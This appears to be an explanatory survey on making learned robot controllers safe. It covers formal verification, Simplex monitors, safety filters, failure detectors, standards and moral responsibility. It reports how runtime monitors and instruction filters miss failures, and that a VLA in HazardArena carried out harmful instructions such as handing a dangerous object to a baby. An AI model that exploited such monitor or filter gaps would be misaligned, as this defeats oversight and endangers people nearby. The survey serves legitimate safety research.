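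Residents could also create new behaviours for the Care-O-bot, so the team provided checks for those too. These checks matter because two sensible rules can conflict. A resident might add a rule that sends the robot to the door when the bell rings, while an existing rule requires it to stay nearby until the resident has taken their medicine. In *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, Qu and Veres (2016) developed algorithms that let a robot check in real time whether its rules, beliefs and planned actions are consistent. Behaviour that a robot learns after deployment is harder to check. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls it a particular challenge for home assistants, because the robot did not have that behaviour when it was certified.

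### Following every possible movement

An arm's position varies continuously, so a program can't list every state. *Reachability analysis* instead tracks a range of positions at once. Suppose the gripper is between 19 and 21 centimetres from a shelf, and at each step it covers half the remaining distance, with an error of up to 1 centimetre. After one step it is between 8.5 and 11.5 centimetres away, and after three it is between 0.6 and 4.4. After four, the lower end of the range is −0.7, so the gripper could hit the shelf. If the engineers make the gripper stop as soon as it is within 4 centimetres of the shelf, it always stays at least 1 centimetre away.

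When a neural network steers the robot, the exact set of reachable positions has a complicated shape, so the software encloses it in a larger, simpler one. If the larger shape avoids the shelf, the robot does too, but if it touches the shelf, the check doesn't establish whether the robot would.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new tool, CLIPPER, on a standard set of 12 problems in which neural networks control simulated machines. CLIPPER solved two of the largest, an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six, neither of which the established tool CORA could decide. Twelve variables can describe the position, orientation and motion of a single rigid body, but an arm with seven joints needs 14, for the angle and speed of each joint, before the model includes any boxes.

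### Bounds on a neural network

Engineers can also verify a network separately from the machine it controls. For example, suppose a tiny network receives a number x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if it is positive and zero otherwise, a second does the same with −x, and the network adds the two outputs. Engineers want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, so a simple calculation gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. If the software splits the range at zero, one unit outputs zero in each half, so the total is at most 1, which proves it. The best tools work in much the same way, with more sophisticated bounds and many more splits.

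Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers produced it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

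The largest network had 138 million parameters, but nearly a third of the problems involved a sentence classifier with only about 4,000. The requirements are also narrow. In the problems closest to robotics, a network must keep recognising an indoor object when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. The box in our bin sits two millimetres further left, which is 200 times that distance.

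Proofs are much harder to obtain for larger disturbances. The competition included networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained in a way that makes proofs possible. One of these networks classified 84% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the answer for 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network built to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

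Vision-language-action models (VLAs) often have billions of parameters, but defining correct behaviour may be a bigger obstacle to verifying them than their size. To prove that a VLA picks up the blue box when instructed to, engineers would have to define which of all possible camera images show a blue box. With such a definition, they would have little need for a neural network to recognise the box.

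### A robot for catching debris

The debris-catching arm is a good example of how these methods work together, because its developers had nearly finished it before anyone tried to verify it. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The arm has to find a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, close its gripper there and pull the motor closer.

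The team wrote the 20 requirements in FRET and proved five of them, which concerned the software that cleans up the camera's depth image and chooses the grip. They did this in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each piece of code must achieve and a theorem prover checks it. They tested eight requirements, including one they had also proved, with programs that examined logs of the robot's behaviour. They neither proved nor monitored three others. One of these required the target to be motionless before contact, which was true in the tests only because nobody set it moving.

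The proofs apply to a Dafny version of the original Python program, with simplified library functions and exact numbers in place of rounded ones. Two of them also prove less than they seem to. The requirement to generate "several candidate grasping points" became a formula stating that the number of candidates is at least zero, which no program could violate. To prove that the cleaned image is never empty, the team made one filter return its whole input whenever it would otherwise have removed every point. The image may then consist entirely of background that the filter should have removed.

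Simulation and hardware differed on requirements that the proofs didn't cover. The gripper was required to apply 180 newtons, which it did in simulation. The physical gripper could apply at most 180 newtons, and not reliably, so the team changed the requirement to between 100 and 180. The arm's safety mode also cut the pull short, so the team lowered the minimum pulling distance from 0.3 to 0.2 (the paper gives the unit as metres in one place and centimetres in another). Relaxing the force requirement may be reasonable, but the evidence that 100 newtons is enough comes from experiments. When the team deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out of the gripper.

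### Symbols around the learned parts, or learning throughout

Roboticists disagree about how to build a robot that people can trust. Some would use a symbolic program, which engineers can verify, to make the decisions and call learned components for vision and movement. Others would train a single network to turn camera images into movements, and would rely on heavy testing.

The best argument for the symbolic design is that it can rule out mistakes before the robot moves. *LEAP* (2026) points out that with a VLA, an invalid action is detected only after it has failed. A planner that tracks what the gripper is holding can rule out picking up a second box in advance. Quartey's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), adds that explicit descriptions of actions can be recombined. A planner that can fetch a book can use the same descriptions to fetch a book and a vase, even if nobody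 has programmed that task. The failures of instruction following strengthen the case for symbolic planning. A planner with "holding the red box" as its goal may misidentify the box, but it won't switch to another task just because that task is more common in the scene.

The best argument for using learning throughout is that something has to produce the symbols. Quartey accepts that building and maintaining the necessary descriptions has taken a lot of engineering, which has limited where symbolic robots can work. The descriptions also depend on perception, which is usually learned, so a proof about the planner relies on the output of an unverified network. A test of the whole robot can expose any weakness, including those nobody thought to model. BERT 2 is strong evidence for this, since the first proof gave near certainty but the trials found a failure in one handover out of eight.

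Symbolic systems are often easier to verify, but learned ones usually scale better, so *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the choice between them as a compromise. Machine learning is not central to eight of its 11 case studies, so most of this evidence comes from robots quite unlike those that run VLAs. One exception is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, where engineers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar and parts of the complete control loop.

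Testing can't realistically show that a serious injury is a one-in-a-million event, and engineers can't prove that a robot will recognise a crushed carton, because no one has a formula for recognising one. It therefore makes more sense to choose between proof and testing for each requirement than for the whole robot. In our warehouse, engineers could prove that a simple program between the policy and the motors stops the arm whenever the sensor reports a hand, whatever the policy does. They could then use tests to measure how often the arm picks the right box.

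Quartey also tries to combine the two by training skills that output a movement and a prediction of its effect, such as "the box is in the gripper". A planner can use these predictions to combine skills and to replan when one fails. But the predictions are learned and can be wrong, so a plan based on them is not guaranteed to succeed.

### Language models that write for a checker

Language models can now do much of the writing that made symbolic planning laborious. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several systems that use them this way. Lang2LTL translates navigation commands into temporal logic for a planner. SELP (2025) has a language model write several formulas for the same command and chooses among them by vote. Another method converts robot programs written by a language model into state machines, which a model checker tests against safety requirements. AI is also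 making proofs easier to produce. *LEAP* notes that language models now produce machine-checked proofs with Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify.

However, a checker can only test a plan against the formula it receives. Suppose the operator says, "Bring me the blue box and never touch the red one." The correct formula is

F(blue delivered) ∧ G(¬ red touched)

If the language model writes F instead of G in the second half, the formula is still valid and easy to satisfy. But it now requires only one moment when the arm isn't touching the red box, so a plan that shoves the box aside would pass.

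This kind of error can be very common. In a test called Planetarium, which *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated ordinary descriptions of tasks into a formal planning language. A program could read 96.1% of the results, and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. About 70% passed both automatic checks but described the wrong task. Current models probably do much better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the checks would be no better at catching the errors that remain. People make these errors too, as in the formula for "several candidate grasping points".

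Voting removes occasional errors but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. Another system, AutoTAMP, uses the language model to compare the planned path with the original instruction, a check that may fail for the same reason. Quartey instead lets the user inspect the robot's interpretation of an instruction before the robot acts. That could work well for a single request, since the operator knows what they meant and can read "eventually deliver the blue box, never touch the red one" in a few seconds. It would work less well for the safety requirements of a whole warehouse, which are longer and not written by any single operator.

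## What can limit the harm when a robot errs in operation?

An operator doesn't need to foresee each of a robot's actions if none of them can do serious harm. Engineers can therefore put an unpredictable component inside a predictable *envelope*, a set of limits that hold whatever the component does. The simplest example is a speed limit. If the moving parts of the warehouse arm weigh 4 kilograms, capping their speed at 0.25 metres per second instead of 0.5 cuts the energy of a collision from 0.5 joules to 0.125, whichever box the arm is reaching for. But the cap also slows picks that would have gone well, so engineers often prefer limits that take effect only near danger.

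### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* is a common way to build such a limit. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally runs the robot but is not guaranteed to be safe. A much simpler safe controller handles dangerous situations. A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the robot in operation, determines which controller runs the robot. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

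The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a warehouse cart drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s², and has a monitor that checks it every tenth of a second. Braking from 2 metres per second takes 1 metre. But before the next check, the learned controller could speed up to 2.2 metres per second and cover 0.21 metres, after which braking would take 1.21 metres. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the cart is within 1.42 metres of the wall. Software can use reachability analysis to make this calculation for more complicated machines as they move, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

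The same paper points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. Our arm's backup only has to stop the arm. The backup is simple enough to verify because it doesn't need to recognise colours or understand instructions.

The learned controller can only operate where engineers have proved that the backup could recover. If they can only prove that the cart brakes at 1 m/s², the monitor has to switch to the backup at 2.63 metres, even if the real brakes are twice as good. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) ease this restriction by giving the monitor several backups and working out the safe region for the current conditions. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when they ran it with a controller trained by imitation.

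A backup also needs to fail for different reasons from the system it protects. If a neural network mistakes a gloved hand for a red box, a second copy of it probably will too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such shared faults, which is a reason to use a different kind of sensor or algorithm for the backup.

### Slowing down before the limit

A *safety filter* adjusts the learned controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Suppose a mobile robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If d is the distance between them, h = d − 0.5. The filter allows h to shrink only at a rate proportional to its current value:

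dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ is the *gain*. With a gain of 1 per second, the robot and the person may approach each other at no more than d − 0.5 metres per second. This limit falls from 1 metre per second at a distance of 1.5 metres to 0.1 at 0.6 metres and zero at 0.5 metres, so the robot can never cross the boundary.

If the policy's command satisfies the limit, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does. Suppose the robot is 1.5 metres from the person and the policy commands 1.4 metres per second towards them and 0.3 sideways. The filter cuts the forward speed to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

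A higher gain lets the robot approach faster but requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit exactly at speed v must slow down at γv, which is 1 m/s² in our example. With a gain of 3, it could approach at 3 m/s from 1.5 metres away, but would need to brake at 9 m/s². The guarantee fails if the robot can't brake that hard. It can also fail if the person moves. At the original gain, someone walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s from 1.5 metres away exceeds the limit even if the robot is standing still. The robot then has to back away at 0.2 m/s, which is impossible if there is a wall behind it.

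The filter controls the estimated distance, which may differ from the real one. If the camera makes the person appear 0.3 metres further away than they are, the filter allows 1.3 metres per second at a true distance of 1.5 metres, and the robot can end up only 0.2 metres from the person. An overestimate of 0.5 metres allows it to touch them. Delay has a similar effect, since a reading that is 0.2 seconds old is 0.2 metres too high when the gap is closing at 1 metre per second. Engineers who know the largest possible error can add it to the required distance, but this makes the robot slower and doesn't help if the camera fails to detect the person.

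Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can also cause *chattering*, or rapid switching between commands. A monitor that only checks a requirement avoids this, but something else must then respond to its warnings. One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* used such a monitor in a simulated warehouse to check the distance between a worker and a robot hanging from an overhead gantry. The limits were based on standards for robots that work alongside people.

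### Detecting that a task is going wrong

A distance limit can't prevent the arm from dropping a box or pulling at a jammed drawer. For these errors, researchers are developing *failure detectors*, which estimate whether a run is likely to fail while it is still under way. These detectors differ mainly in the signals they use.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained the detector FAIL-Detect on successful runs only. Its most effective version measures how unusual the current camera images and robot state are compared with those runs. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads a VLA's internal activity and learns from both successful and failed runs. It relies on this activity looking similar whenever the policy is failing, so it may also work on tasks that were not in its training data.

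SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including those before anything went wrong. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, instead marked the moment when the robot first went off course, but used these labels for only 15% of the training runs to save work. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe to estimate how much of the task remains. If a pick usually takes ten seconds and the probe estimates after five that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind schedule. The alarm sounds when this gap becomes too large, so a slow run that would have succeeded can also set it off.

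Three of these detectors were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect reported balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the failures it detected and the successful runs in which it raised no alarm.

| Detector | Measure | In simulation | On physical robots |
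|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Balanced accuracy | About 76% | About 74% |
| SAFE | AUC on new tasks | 78% | At most 64% |
| FailureSpot | AUC on new tasks | 56% to 83%, depending on the policy | Not tested |
| Progress probes | AUC | 79% | 78% |

The figures for FAIL-Detect average the results of whichever scoring method did best in each setting, so any single method would do worse. Even 74% accuracy would produce many false alarms if failures were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 runs failed, a detector that correctly classified 74% of failures and 74% of successes would give 74 true alarms and 234 false ones.

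With the policy π0, Ma and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 81.8% on new tasks, well above SAFE's 67.7%. With another policy, OpenVLA, neither detector was much better than guessing. OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, so the researchers could not use one of their training signals, the disagreement between overlapping chunks of movements.

The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) sounds an alarm if successive chunks keep contradicting each other or if the policy's internal activity is very different from its activity on the training data. It worked well on most of six physical tasks and added only 1% to 2% to the time needed to compute a movement. However, it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, such as an arm that smoothly picks up the blue box after a request for the red one.

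### Setting the alarm

The alarm sounds when the failure score crosses a threshold. Most of these detectors set the threshold using conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to choose when to ask a question. Engineers record the scores from a set of successful runs and set the threshold so that no more than, say, 5% of new successful runs should cross it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that the threshold usually varies during a run because scores change as a task progresses, so a fixed threshold could be too strict at one stage and too lenient at another.

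This limits the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. As with KnowNo, the limit holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. In SAFE's tests on new tasks, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of five settings. Xu and colleagues had a more severe problem when a physical robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set under the old conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. They restored some accuracy by setting new thresholds with successful runs from the new conditions, but a robot in a home will often meet conditions for which nobody has recorded successful runs.

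### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, examined this using 66 simulated failures by the policy OpenVLA-OFT. They restored the simulation to many earlier points in each failed run and tried several times to complete the task from each point. They called a point recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least half.

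Of 66 failures, only 14 had a point from which the robot could still have recovered by continuing with its policy. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also pause, release what it was holding if necessary, back away and try again. For those 34, the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220. One detector, which sounded an alarm when the gripper had made no progress for a while, caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133. A recovery routine can also make things worse. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

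FailureSpot's results are more encouraging about timing. At its most accurate setting, its alarms came, on average, before the moment people had marked as the start of the failure. But that doesn't show the robot could still have recovered, and Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work.

If the only response is to stop and start again, false alarms quickly outweigh the benefit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted each reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful run as 0.1. Letting a failed run continue to its time limit wasted about 0.23 units, whereas interrupting a successful one cost about 1.24, mostly for the reset and the new attempt. The policy had about 6.3 successes for every failure, so even a detector that caught every failure immediately could afford to interrupt only this share of successful runs:

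0.23 / (6.3 × 1.24) ≈ 2.9%

The full range across the two main tests was 2.0% to 3.3%. A detector modelled on SAFE, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, interrupted 26.5% of successful runs. None of the detectors clearly reduced costs in the main tests, although the SAFE-style one sometimes did with weakened policies that failed more often.

This calculation counts lost time but not damage, and every failure in the simulation was a robot running out of time. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to five resets, which an immediate alarm would prevent. By the same calculation, the perfect detector would be worth using even if it interrupted up to about 41% of successful runs. A detector that isn't worth using where failures only waste time, as on an arm that sorts soap, might therefore be well worth using where they can cause damage, as on an arm that handles drain cleaner.

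The study also found a problem with how researchers score detectors. Since every failed run lasted until the time limit, a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the AUC of the detector based on lack of progress fell from 98% to 64%. SAFE's simulated tests avoid this problem by scoring successes and failures over the same length of time.

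### Stopping without causing an accident

The usual last resort for a factory arm is an emergency stop. Pressing the button cuts power to the motors, immediately or after a controlled stop, and brakes then hold the joints. This works well if someone can reach the button in time, but it can leave a person pinned under the stationary arm, so rescuers also need a way to move it.

Engineers define a driverless car's *minimal-risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. Stopping in the middle of a motorway or on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than driving on. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes gently at 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop, and must steer to the side of the road in that time. After a fault, it therefore needs enough working sensors, steering and power to drive safely for those 10 seconds.

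Cutting power is even less suitable for a robot that has to balance or stay in the air. If a humanoid 1.6 metres tall toppled like a rigid rod, the top of its head would hit the floor at almost 7 metres per second. A drone that lost power 20 metres up would hit the ground at nearly 20 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A humanoid therefore has to crouch or sit before it switches off, and a drone has to land. Controlling either manoeuvre during an emergency is difficult, so the backup controller is much harder to verify than a brake.

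*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal may fail. If it loses the signal, the drone is meant to retrace its path and land. The engineers tested this in a laboratory and in simulation, because the drone could hit a person or the walls on the way back and, in the worst case, start a fire.

Research on humanoids increasingly includes ways to handle falls and hardware faults. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety. Fewer dealt with standards, and researchers were slow to take up the important ones.

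### Standards for robots that can fall over

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds requirements on cybersecurity and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. But the standard was written for robot arms and the systems around them. According to a proposal for a new standard hosted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. A third standard, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

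ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill that gap. It would cover industrial robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia dates the project's working-draft stage to June 2025. The project has since reached a committee draft, which is open for consultation. The standard would apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home. A second part will deal with installing these robots for particular uses.

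ANSI, the American standards institute, now lists a third part of R15.08, a series of American standards for industrial mobile robots. This part, from 2026, sets out users' responsibilities for safe operation in their own workplaces.

China is planning a much larger set of rules for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft government guideline proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering testing, safety and other subjects. In December 2026, the industry ministry also announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards. 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that these include standards for electrical and mechanical safety and one for ethical design, which would require a humanoid to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. These are still proposals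 to write standards, so manufacturers don't yet have to follow them.

### Safe movements with harmful results

A care robot can carry the wrong medicine to a patient without coming too close to anyone, moving too fast or triggering a failure detector. Limits on movement can't prevent this error, because the robot would move the same way if it were delivering the right medicine. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for a robot's ability to avoid collisions and also respect what people consider safe in a particular context.

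*HazardArena* (2026) tested how readily a robot carries out harmful instructions that need the same movements as harmless ones. Researchers trained the VLA π0 on safe tasks only, such as handing over a harmless object, and ran it on a physical Franka arm with 100 trials per condition. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. It completed the hazardous task of handing a dangerous object to a baby in 82% of trials, and that of mixing cleaning products in 17%. It probably failed more often at mixing because it lacked the skill, since it completed only 29% of the matching safe tasks.

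After further training with examples of refusal, the arm completed only 0.4% of the hazardous tasks and 47.4% of the safe ones. This is a large improvement with no loss of ability, but the result covers only five kinds of hazard, so it doesn't show how the robot would respond to an unfamiliar one. The researchers also warn that failing to complete a harmful task is not the same as refusing it. For example, a robot might try to carry a knife to a baby and drop it on the way.

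A separate filter could check instructions before they reach the policy. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) notes that existing text filters mostly look for explicit harm. They may therefore miss an instruction like "move the ladder away from the window so that he can't climb down", which only the stated reason makes harmful.

Other filters turn spoken rules into limits on movement. In *From Words to Safety*, a language module converts a rule such as "stay away from the wet floor" into a standard form, a vision module locates the area in three dimensions, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of it while changing its planned movement as little as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a single filter that takes rules in words. When the rule named one object to avoid, the filter kept the arm away from that object but still let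 it touch a harmless one. In a block-stacking test, the filter usually guided the arm to the right cube, but the robot often failed to finish the stack.

These filters still depend on someone stating the right rule and on the robot recognising what the rule refers to. "Never give a patient the wrong medicine" is a clear rule, but a camera can't show which medicine is right for whom. A hospital could instead require the robot to scan the bottle and the patient's wristband, and keep the bottle locked in a compartment unless both match the prescription. This replaces a difficult judgement about meaning with a simple comparison, which engineers can verify. The scan won't catch a mistake in the prescription, and someone has to design a similar check for every other error that could cause serious harm.

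## Is anyone morally responsible for what nobody could predict?

Robots will cause some harm however carefully engineers limit them. Suppose a warehouse arm passes its tests but then sends a customer a box of drain cleaner by mistake, and nobody could have predicted the error. The law may make the company pay, but that doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that as machines learn more of their behaviour, there are more and more cases in which nobody deserves blame.

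### The argument for a responsibility gap

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, break Matthias's reasoning into steps. It amounts to this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action on that basis.
2. The programmers, makers and users of a learning robot may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use.
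3. They therefore can't choose their own actions in the light of what it will do, so they lack full control over the results.
4. None of them is responsible for the harm it causes. Nobody else is either, so there is a responsibility gap.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) describes a similar argument about weapons that Robert Sparrow made in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. But Sparrow argued that the designers aren't responsible, because they built the aircraft to learn behaviour they had not scripted. He thought the commander isn't responsible either, because he is much like an officer whose subordinate disobeys an order. And he thought the aircraft can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.

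Matthias's argument relies on the limits of prediction, while Sparrow's relies mainly on the idea that the robot acts for its own reasons. Sparrow argues that a robot could be independent enough that people are not responsible for its actions, but not capable enough to be responsible for them itself.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, divide the gap into a causal part, the loss of control over what a system does, and an epistemic part, the loss of understanding of how it does it. Engineers who give a driverless car the ability to overtake have causal control over that ability but may not understand how the car will use it. With a conventional machine, they can test one unit and expect the thousandth to behave the same way. If each robot keeps learning after delivery, two units of the same model can come to behave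 differently, and neither may match the one that passed the tests. A fleet that runs one fixed policy avoids this problem, but its makers may still not be able to explain why a robot arm chose the red box.

### Foreseeing a risk without foreseeing the act

People can be responsible for an event they couldn't have predicted. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of someone who uses a device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous. They can't predict or control what it will do, but we can still reasonably hold them responsible for any harm it causes, because they chose to use it. Nyholm concludes that unpredictability alone doesn't create a responsibility gap, and that the robot would also have to be an agent in some substantial sense.

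If a robot injures someone on 1% of its runs, the chance of at least one injury over 500 runs is 99.3%, so its operator could hardly claim afterwards that the injury was unforeseeable. Miller (2025) applies the same reasoning to weapons in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. In Miller's view, if politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and might kill many people, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows from deploying it.

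In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object that knowing about a risk doesn't make someone responsible for the result. For example, a tourist who knows that muggers exist, takes sensible precautions and still gets mugged isn't at fault.

Neither example is much like deploying a robot. The mugger freely chose to attack, and in both cases the tourist is the victim, whereas a robot's owner exposes other people to the risk. A careful driver is a better example for their side. Every driver knows that driving sometimes kills people, but we don't usually blame one who hits a child who ran into the road if the driver was sober, attentive and within the speed limit. So foreseeing a risk isn't enough for blame, and it must also have been wrong to take the risk or to take it in that way. This still undermines Matthias's argument, because people can decide whether a risk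 is acceptable without being able to predict any single act.

### Whether starting the robot is enough control

Matthias's third step overlooks that people decide whether to use the robot at all. Calderonio (2025) bases an argument on this decision in *The Start Button Problem*. In the paper's example, a car factory runs without people, except that someone must press a button to start each production cycle. When the robots find that a part is missing, they make a substitute that wasn't in the design instead of stopping. Calderonio argues that the robots executed a program that allowed for such changes rather than making a decision, and that the program would never have run if nobody had pressed the button. Likewise, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have chosen not to, and could foresee that it might make errors.

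Calderonio considers the objection that a programmer could add a line of code that makes a machine disregard its instructions at random. He replies that the refusals would still not be the machine's own, because the will behind them is the programmer's.

The argument shows that somebody always has some control, but it is less convincing about who has it and how much they should answer for. Calderonio concedes that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the factory's improvised car may be too much, since they could neither foresee nor control the change. He later treats error in general as foreseeable. Asking what kind of error the person could foresee seems a better way to measure responsibility. An operator who starts a sorting arm can expect that it will sometimes take the wrong box, but perhaps not that it will pull down a sprinkler pipe and flood the building.

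The person who presses the button may also have had little choice. A warehouse worker who starts the arm every morning supplies what Calderonio calls the last relevant will. But the owner decided to buy the arm, saw its test results and could have kept drain cleaner out of the bin. If the owner never told the worker about the error rate, the owner had most of the control that matters for blame.

Sparrow compared programmers to parents, who stop being responsible for their children once the children have left their care. Simpson and Müller accept that a child's act can leave nobody fully responsible, as when two ten-year-olds murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993 and their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they point out that adults who give weapons to child soldiers are clearly responsible, because they entrust a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it. It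 is also negligent to let a learner driver drive alone, however close they are to passing the test. Deploying a robot is much more like these cases than like raising a child.

Matthias also considers the programmers, makers and users one at a time, and none of them may have had full control. Miller replies that people can be jointly responsible. In his example of a drone strike, a soldier reports a suspect, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They all share responsibility for the killing, although none of them did it alone. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that a group could then hold a member responsible who was neither reckless nor negligent, or that nobody would be held to account because everyone was responsible. These worries are a good reason to look at what each person did and knew, but not to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

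### Who answers for a tolerated failure

Simpson and Müller give the most detailed account of when taking a risk is acceptable. They start with the example of a bridge. Its designers can't make it indestructible, so someone has to decide how reliable it should be, given what it costs, how useful it is, and who would suffer if it failed. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the *tolerance level*. For example, the bridge might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons.

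If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps us work out who is to blame. A driver who ignored the sign and crossed in a 7-ton truck is responsible. An engineer who put too much sand in the concrete is responsible, and probably the official who inspected the work is too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroyed a well-built bridge, nobody may be responsible, because making the bridge strong enough to survive would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere.

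For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product met the required standard. Suppose an anti-malarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, we can't judge the drug until we know what happened to the others. Simpson and Müller say that a company selling a drug within that limit is still responsible for the harm, and may owe the patient compensation, but isn't blameworthy, because it did what morality required.

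Suppose an acceptable robot arm sends out one wrong box per 1,000 picks, and another sends out two. Over 10,000 picks, the second arm will send out about 20 wrong boxes instead of 10. Someone is to blame for the extra ten, but no investigation could establish which of the 20 they were. We can blame people for building, approving or using a substandard arm, but not for a particular wrong box.

The people who set the tolerance level are also answerable for it. Simpson and Müller place the responsibility on the public if an engineer builds to the legal standard and has a good excuse for not knowing that it is too low. They also argue that authorities have a moral duty to regulate machines that impose risks on people who haven't agreed to those risks.

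A lower total number of deaths isn't enough to make a risk acceptable. Simpson and Müller develop an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
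| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than policy E, but it makes one million people five times more likely to die for the sake of everyone else. Policy G benefits some people more than others but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller would allow a robot that distributes risk like policy G, provided its makers have reduced the remaining risk as far as they can. A robot arm that spares warehouse workers from back injuries but sends more drain cleaner to customers is closer to policy F.

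Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reject the general idea that a tolerable error rate can turn individual harms into accidents. They say an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for any wrong they commit. This is true of deliberate or careless wrongs, but we often excuse an honest mistake by an employee who took proper care. They also say Simpson and Müller argue that the benefits of autonomous machines override concerns about responsibility. That seems unfair, since Simpson and Müller reject policy F even though it saves more lives than policy E.

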